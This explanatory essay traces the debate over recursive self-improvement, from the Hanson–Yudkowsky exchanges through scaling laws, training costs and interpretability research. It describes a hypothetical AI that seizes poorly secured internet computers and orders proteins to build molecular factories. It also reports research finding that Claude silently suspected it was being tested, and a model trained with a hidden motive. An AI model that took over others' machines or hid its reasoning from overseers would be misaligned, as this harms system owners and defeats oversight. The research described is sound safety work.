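If y starts at 1 and p is 2, y becomes infinite at time 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 0.5, y reaches 36 at time 10 and 121 at time 20. For any p between 0 and 1, y keeps growing, though by a smaller and smaller percentage, and never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a high p, mainly that evolution and human culture had not slowed down, but the mathematics doesn't determine its value.

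#### Engelbart and the value of content

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the best ones to itself, and stay closed until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. Engelbart realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team to do this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large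 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart had failed because his team's output did not feed back strongly enough into its own abilities. That is a reasonable reply about Engelbart, whose tools did not change his colleagues' brains, but it doesn't address the thousands of small insights that an AI would also need.

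The same disagreement came up over Cyc, the project Lenat started after Eurisko, which aimed to give a computer common sense by entering vast amounts of everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson titled a post "I Heart Cyc", while Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Rewriting a small core program might greatly improve an AI whose ability comes mainly from its architecture, but it can't do much for one whose ability comes mainly from accumulated content.

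#### Trade, copying and past growth

Hanson also noted that leaders gain less of an advantage when rivals can see and copy what they do, when everyone uses the same standards, and when firms buy parts from one another, since suppliers then share in the winner's gains. He thought these conditions explained why farming and industry had spread more evenly than the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated all its competitors.

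Yudkowsky accepted the list. He added that competitors with very different designs would have less use for each other's discoveries, and that a competitor that could quickly turn its output into greater ability would pull ahead. The two men agreed to a surprising extent about which factors mattered, but disagreed about whether AI projects would resemble firms that trade with one another or closed systems that rely mostly on their own output.

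Hanson counted three great accelerations in past growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The changes in growth rate looked roughly similar in size. If changes to the improver mattered most, the arrival of human minds should have stood out. He also did not believe that writing, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a change that reached the improver, had caused farming, because few early farmers could write and what people wrote did little for farming.

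Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that farming hadn't occurred to him as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect changes to the improver to cause future speedups if such changes didn't match past ones. Yudkowsky's general answer was that history contains no case of an AI modifying its own basic algorithms. He compared extending past trends to such a case to predicting how a bird flies outside the atmosphere. This is a fair warning about Hanson's method, but it also weakens the historical support for Yudkowsky's own theory.

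#### How much hardware?

In the debate, Yudkowsky also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, though he said he had no real numbers behind the guess. He also described an AI that would need another fifty years to make its planned improvements, but could avoid the delay by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet and gaining several orders of magnitude more computing power.

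In one exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI could order custom proteins by mail and use them to start building its own molecular factories. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed, since a week-old box would have to know enough to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general factories. That supports the idea that molecular factories are possible, but an AI would still need to learn to design them, and might have to run many slow experiments first. People still disagree about whose view later events support.

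### Returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the argument in economic terms. An AI can invest its thinking in better algorithms, faster computers or more computers. Yudkowsky asked how much additional thinking the AI would gain in return, and whether it could keep reinvesting the gains.

He introduced k using the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite, k is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the output would have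 doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

Yudkowsky used uranium only as an analogy for minds, but it shows why the time between rounds of improvement matters so much. An AI that can improve by rewriting its software or renting more computers gains quickly, but the same gain could take years if it has to wait for someone to build a chip factory.

He then described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each extra unit of ability costs far more than the last. If 1,000 units of effort yield 3 units of improvement, as they would if returns followed a base-10 logarithm, reinvesting those 3 units raises the yield only to about 3.001. Millions of artificial John von Neumanns, copies of the famously brilliant mathematician, would achieve only a little more than one.
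- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI behaves like the rest of the economy and gradually speeds it up, and no single system accounts for much of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with quick returns).** One AI improves its software, buys or steals much more hardware, and uses its new abilities to develop nanotechnology.

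The evidence he collected was mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in playing strength. But with better software, Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 using about a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue had needed to reach around 2,700. Intel had to spend exponentially more on research to keep improving its chips, but the chips improved even faster than the spending grew. Successive advances in intelligence among human ancestors did not each take ten times as long as the one before. But science seemed to need more and more researchers to maintain the same pace.

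Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases. He wanted a model of the underlying causes that could account for all of them, rather than an argument over which historical curve most resembles AI. This was an improvement on the 2008 debate, in which each side argued from its favourite comparisons.

Yudkowsky gave one example of how such a model might change a forecast. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the engineers then become programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes 9, then 4.5, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't take this result literally, because physical limits would intervene and engineers also need equipment that can keep up with their thinking. But he thought that much faster engineers should produce at least some speedup, unless chips became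 much harder to design at exactly the same time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later put the problem in a compact form, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As an AI takes over more of the work, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Whether it takes off depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises too. Neither Bostrom's equation nor Yudkowsky's paper gives a measured value for k. More recent work, including Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still models the same feedback loop.

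### Does rewriting code add anything to learning?

Yudkowsky's argument treats changing the machinery of thought as especially important. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes this. It opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code a day until he learned about loops, which let a computer repeat an instruction that is written only once. The point is that a new idea can help a programmer more than working faster.

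A programmer who had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards wrote in the post that he could now do in a few lines what had once taken a whole box of cards. He concluded that humans were already improving exponentially at programming, by learning and inventing ideas, and he had seen no argument that rearranging the brain's lower levels would work better. This weakens the sharp distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but an AI could in principle do both, so changing its machinery might still add something.

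His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI of average human ability wouldn't know how to build an AI, because the average person doesn't. To improve itself much, it would have to do better than thousands of brilliant specialists, each with a career's worth of experience. The loop might therefore not start until the AI was well above the human level, even if a codic cortex helped with the more routine parts of programming.

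### Possible limits

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the reasons such a loop might stop. He defined recursive self-improvement much as Yudkowsky had. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. He knew of no working software that met the definition. A compiler applied to itself, for example, might improve by 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon not at all.

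Some of the limits are too remote to matter much for a takeoff. Physics restricts how much computation a given amount of matter can do, but present computers are nowhere near that limit. Some problems leave no room for improvement. For example, researchers have already found perfect play in checkers. But an AI could still become far more capable than people at everything else.

Yampolskiy describes a result by Matt Mahoney that limits how much information a program can gain by repeatedly rewriting itself without outside input. The information in its nth version can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of n, because that version can be reproduced from the original program and the number n by running the process n times. A million rewrites add only about 20 bits. The limit doesn't apply to an AI that reads or runs experiments, since it constantly takes in new information. It also doesn't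 rule out large gains in capability, because a short program can be much more capable than a long one.

Yampolskiy also offered an informal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argued that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting is part of how it solves the problem, so it had the ability all along. This relies on a very broad definition of ability, which ignores how long the program takes. A program that rewrites itself to solve a problem in one minute instead of a thousand years has improved in the ways its users care about.

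The difficulties of testing and self-understanding seem more likely to keep k low. An AI has to judge whether its new version is better, but a change may improve its chess and worsen its poker, and nobody has a good test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Small bugs may also build up unnoticed until they affect the AI's judgement of its successors. And a more intelligent program may be harder to understand. A squirrel can't work out how a squirrel's brain works, and an AI's complexity might also grow faster than its ability to understand itself.

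In the 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the jump to come when an AI understood how to do AI theory as human researchers do. He did not think access to source code was enough. A reader objected that he was still assuming an AI would be mostly "written in the code". The reader expected a working AI's code to be fairly small and already well optimized, with the mind coming from learning. Such an AI would have much less to gain from rewriting its code than Yudkowsky had supposed, unless it could find a better way to learn.

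## How did AI actually advance?

The reader who objected to *Hard Takeoff* in 2008 was right about the AI systems that followed, whose training code is fairly short and whose abilities come from learning.

The program that trains a language model takes a passage from a huge collection of text and divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network whose weights start out as random numbers, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For each weight, the program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the actual next token more likely, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

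Nobody tells the network what to learn, but picking up some geography makes it better at completing "The capital of Peru is", and picking up some arithmetic makes it better at predicting a page of worked sums. In Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones, by contrast, programmers would have written the first concepts by hand.

### From labelling pictures to long reasoning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is usually dated to 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture, from 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right label about 15% of the time, and the runner-up about 26%. Rival teams had mostly designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for, while AlexNet learned its features from 1.2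 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards sold for video games. The main ideas were decades old, and *AI Generations* (2025) points out that the breakthrough could not have happened without them. AlexNet showed how well they worked with enough data and cheap parallel computing.

In 2017 researchers at Google published a network design called the transformer. Many language networks at the time were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which Schmidhuber had helped invent in the 1990s. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, so a detail from the first page may be lost by the tenth. A transformer can use any earlier token within its range directly. It can also process every position in a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

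OpenAI then made transformers much larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3, with much the same design, had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Companies later also trained their models on people's ratings of answers, which helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as networks grow may in fact develop gradually. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, built a series of models of increasing size. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the notes published with one of them, reports that models trained with less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations score near chance on hard tests, even while the probability they assign to the right answers rises smoothly.

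The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The model writes out a long series of steps to solve a problem, often in mathematics or programming. The training program checks the answer and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model can also work for longer on a harder question, so extra compute helps during answering as well as training.

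The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Eighteen months of gains therefore came from the later stages of training. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason.

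### Scaling laws

Companies paid for larger networks partly because they could predict some of the benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a network predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, a typical p is about 13.5%.

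The loss fell smoothly as the researchers added weights, data or compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect, so there was little to gain from carefully redesigning its proportions.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the effect of size from the effect of data:

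L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss the formula predicts at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect network would make this much error.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having a network of limited size. A and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.
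- B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text, with B and b estimated in the same way.

Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was too large for the compute used. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

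The formula shows why, with other researchers' later corrections to its constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085, b = 0.366). Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its predicted loss, and its limited data adds 0.132. For Chinchilla, size adds 0.082 and data adds 0.075. The predicted loss falls from 2.000 for Gopher to 1.974 for Chinchilla because Gopher had enough weights but too little training text.

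#### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That is 11% of the total loss, because their formula has no separate term, E, for the part that no network could remove.

The reducible part, L − E, falls faster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for it. They report a value of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), halving the loss requires multiplying the compute by 2 to the power of 1/exponent.

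| Source of the exponent | Exponent | What it applies to | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | total loss | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | reducible loss | 19% | about 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | reducible loss | 30% | about 90 times |

The first row is partly fictional, because a network can't halve its total loss if most of it is irreducible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any such law as a local summary of measurements, not a universal theorem. Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into usefulness, as the Marin models with near-chance test scores show.

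#### What later work revised

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that network size and the amount of text should grow in the same proportion. The earlier team had tested mostly small networks and used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long training runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

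The 2022 formula also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the published graphs and found that the printed constants fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The printed constants implied about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected constants, used in the Gopher example above, imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

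As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, companies now deliberately train small networks on far more text than that ratio recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but companies also have to pay to run the model, and a smaller network is cheaper to run.

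Forecasts from scaling laws can be very accurate. Before its largest run, Marin published a forecast of the final loss based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual result, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give a reason not to expect such accuracy every time. They took four published sets of results, fitted a curve to each by the standard method, and then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the original compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

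### How much came from compute, and how much from better methods?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They added publication year to the scaling law, so that a later network could count as if it had more weights and data than it did. From the size of this adjustment, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

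Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute, while the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to better algorithms. They estimated that the transformer alone was worth about seven times the compute, with an interval of 3 to 46.

The method assumes that everyone publishing in the same year has equally good software. In a later essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho conceded that this assumption might have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess had nevertheless risen to about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, once it included the later stages of training.

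Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most contributed less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes since the LSTM made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after they included other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

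They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extended the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data contributed 3.7. Together, those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

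On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions came from using a few inventions with more and more compute. If a company trains the same modern type of transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the estimate for 2023 assumes that the trends continue up to about 100,000 times more compute. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the one Ho and colleagues reached, and better data may explain part of the difference.

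Patel and Han tested this by training different years' network designs on different years' public collections of text. At 10¹⁹ operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, while improvements in design had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. They think research on design still mattered, mainly because it made huge training runs possible, since networks can become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. An experiment on small networks would miss most of that benefit.

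The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post, argues that three well-known estimates of about the same size measure different things, including the costs of both training and running a model, so agreement between such figures can be misleading. The evidence supports a large role for better methods, but they seem to have helped as much as they did because compute was also growing.

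### What a leading model costs

Training AlexNet took about 10¹⁷ operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that training a leading model in 2026 takes about 3 × 10²⁶, three billion times as many. Epoch AI's largest listed estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4.

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost about 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has grown more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023. If these rates are roughly comparable, about three-quarters of the growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending. Developers have also trained models for longer, but Epoch AI expects this to stop helping around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

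GPT-3 cost an estimated $4 million to $5 million to train, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for 2026's leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that single runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. It also prices a cluster of 100,000 specialized chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

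These figures leave out most of the research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Yudkowsky had thought $1 billion would be enough for his entire project. They estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending went on the final training of released models, and the rest on experiments, generating data, basic research and other development work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

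### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Over a typical project, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so building in expert knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method can use it while the built-in knowledge gets in the way.

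The hand-built domain modules in Yudkowsky's *Plan to Singularity* were an example of what Sutton warned against, and the *Plan* had explicitly rejected the idea that simple principles plus hardware would be enough. But Sutton doesn't say which general method will work, and he leaves room for a great deal of human ingenuity in finding one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks pressed this point six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people had designed an important part of the image-recognition networks that supposedly learned everything. Networks like AlexNet use convolution, which applies the same feature detector across the whole picture, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks also noted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing.

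Later measurements partly support both men. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's proportions barely matter, but that the choice between a transformer and an LSTM matters a great deal at large scale. Matching the transformer's gains with hardware alone would have been very expensive. Still, the transformer architecture has almost no knowledge about language or the world built into it. It won because it made better use of additional compute, which is what Sutton said a good method should do.

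Brooks's worry about hardware was also reasonable, but compute kept growing because companies made up for slower chip improvement by spending far more. Sutton's explanation is therefore incomplete for the years since 2020, because cheaper computation accounts for only about a quarter of the growth. Budgets can't keep growing several times faster than the economy forever.

Human knowledge also remained part of AI. It came from the training data, as books, websites, computer code and people's ratings of answers. Developers did not have to decide how to represent this knowledge, which had been very difficult in hand-built systems, but Patel and Han's results show how much depends on choosing and cleaning the text.

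Some researchers think scaling has already produced most of its gains. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI after AlexNet, described roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, to be followed by another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with the first stage of training and can scale up that stage again.

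### Who made the improvements?

For most of this period, people made the improvements, and the networks did not design their successors. Researchers invented the transformer, worked out how to balance a network's size against the amount of training data, and tried thousands of smaller changes. Chip companies supplied faster hardware, and other workers collected text, labelled pictures and rated answers.

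Researchers also didn't need to understand a network to improve it. They could change the training code, train a model, test it, and keep the change if the scores went up. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this close loop between testing and development as a distinctive feature of the field and a reason abilities have advanced faster than the theory needed to explain them. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to depend on an AI's understanding of its own design, but deep learning improved quickly without anyone having that understanding.

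In Yudkowsky's terms, a training run is weak self-improvement at most, because the rule for changing the weights stays fixed. Even AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and so faced stronger opponents as it improved, used the same learning algorithm throughout.

Networks began to help train other networks. In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers also use models to write training text for later models. In both cases, people still chose the teacher, the data and the method. That began to change when models started writing much of the laboratories' code.

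## Can a neural network understand and rewrite itself?

In the seed AI plan, an AI that knew what its parts were for could find ways to improve them and check that an improvement would not change its goals. Deep learning made both tasks harder, because training spreads a network's abilities, and whatever goals it has, across billions of unlabelled weights.

### Which part is the source code?

In 2023 a LessWrong user argued that recursive self-improvement was mostly no longer relevant to deep learning, because large networks met none of the criteria for a seed AI. Nobody designs their inner workings, which training finds by a kind of search. They also lack the clear modules of well-written software, so an AI that inspected its own weights would struggle to find a flaw and fix it. The user expected AI systems to help train more capable successors, but thought the cost of each successor would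 slow the process down. A network might eventually learn to understand and rewrite its own workings, but probably only long after AI had become dangerous or changed the world in other ways.

One reply to this objection was that the original argument was about improving source code, and a network's weights are more like compiled code. On this view, the source code of a deep learning system is the code that defines the network, collects its data, trains it and puts it to use. A capable model could read and edit all of that today.

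The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that programmers improve software without reading the compiled machine code, and AI researchers improved networks for a decade without reading the weights. But a network isn't a translation of its training code in the way a compiled program is a translation of its source code. The code that trains a language model contains nothing about Peru or arithmetic, and the same code run on different text produces a different network. Another participant in the exchange similarly said that deep learning packs code and data together in the weights. An AI could therefore understand all of its training code and still know very little about its own mind.

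Compiling a program is also quick, while training a large network can take months. One participant described a loop in which models propose new AI designs, an automatic test scores them, and the best models propose the next round. They estimated that the search would need several thousand candidates and that each would cost at least $2 million to train, so a search with 3,000 candidates would cost at least $6 billion.

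Some people hoped that an AI could avoid retraining by learning to predict the effects of changing particular weights, much as AI had learned to predict how proteins fold. The original post expressed doubt about this. Knowing which way to move a weight requires running the network on examples and measuring its errors, which training already does. A shortcut may exist, but it would have to work better than training, which already works very well.

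The two sides also disagreed about how much an AI could gain from better source code. The author accepted that an AI might improve its training code, but expected modest gains, because each step in intelligence would require disproportionately more compute than the last, whatever the algorithm. Others replied that much better methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data and use far less energy.

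The history of the transformer favours the second group. Returns to compute still diminish, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they diminish more slowly with transformers than with LSTMs.

#### Does the scaling record settle it?

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, another LessWrong post, tried to use results from deep learning to estimate k, the size of each gain relative to the one before. Its author thought the scaling laws implied a k below 1, since steady gains in performance take ever more compute and data. If self-improvement followed an equally steady trend, researchers could measure k in small, harmless models to forecast what larger ones would do.

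This inference from scaling laws to k leaves out a step. A scaling law describes how the results of a fixed method improve with more compute, but k also depends on what the improved network does next. If halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues' data implied, then to halve it again without more hardware, the improved network would have to find methods that use compute about 90 times as efficiently. The scaling law doesn't predict whether it will find them. The author allowed for something like this, noting that scaling might carry a model past a threshold where stronger forms of self-improvement begin.

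The post described much less progress on self-improvement itself. Some models had improved by training on their own best answers, but the author guessed, with 65% confidence, that repeating this would bring diminishing returns. Automated searches for better network designs and learning rules had not yet produced a widely used method.

The reply about compiled code was right that self-improvement doesn't require an AI to read its weights. But it shifted the question from an AI that edits itself to an AI that programs its successor. Whether a network can edit itself depends on how much anyone, including the network, can learn about its weights.

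### What can researchers read in a network?

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow.

Neural networks are hard to understand mainly because one artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. The most detailed attempt of 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

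The researchers first trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original model. It had 30 million features in place of the original neurons, and only a few of them were active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, then removed the links that mattered little, which left a diagram of the steps the model might have taken. To test it, they suppressed or boosted some of the features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they expected from the diagram.

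In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" became active before it began the line ending in that word.

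Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing. The readable network is an imperfect copy of the model, and the method takes as given the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning for one problem.

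#### From diagrams to plain text

A newer method trains a model to read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from three copies of the same model. The first copy processes some text as usual, and the researchers record its activations. The second copy describes those activations in words, and the third tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, since a description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the same information.

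Anthropic used this to look for things its models registered but did not write down. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

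In another experiment, researchers gave a small Claude model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe. An investigator with the new tool identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the data that caused it. With other interpretability tools, the investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Those percentages are still low, and the descriptions are sometimes false. In one case the tool described a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Researchers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on everything a model does would take a great deal of computation.

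In July 2026, Anthropic reported a related discovery, a collection of activity patterns inside Claude that it calls the J-space. Each pattern corresponds to a word that is active in the model's processing, whether or not the model writes it. The J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. A network can therefore develop something like the organized workspace that Yudkowsky expected programmers to build, but people have to discover it afterwards.

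#### Editing the weights

The Texas experiment changed the network's activity for one prompt but not its weights. Other researchers have edited the weights. Barez and colleagues describe ROME, a 2022 method for changing a single fact. It adds noise to a prompt until the network loses the answer, then restores the original activity one layer at a time to find which layer does most to bring the answer back. It then makes a small change to that layer's weights so the network gives a different answer.

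Editing a model with ROME or its successor MEMIT often damaged its other abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, AlphaEdit in 2025 and CrispEdit in 2026 largely reduced these side effects and made the edits more effective. Another method, PISCES, can reduce a model's accuracy on a chosen subject to near chance while preserving its general abilities.

These methods can replace a fact or remove knowledge of a subject. A seed AI would have the harder task of finding the part of itself that limits its reasoning and replacing it with a better one. Knowing where a network stores a fact helps little with that, so people who want a network to reason better still train it.

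### Can a model report on its own workings?

A seed AI was supposed to know its own design, but today's models often describe theirs wrongly. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. It had learned to add during training and had separately learned how people explain addition.

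That doesn't rule out other kinds of self-knowledge. In 2025, Lindsey tested for such knowledge by planting known patterns in Claude models and asking the models about them (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word, such as "dust". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

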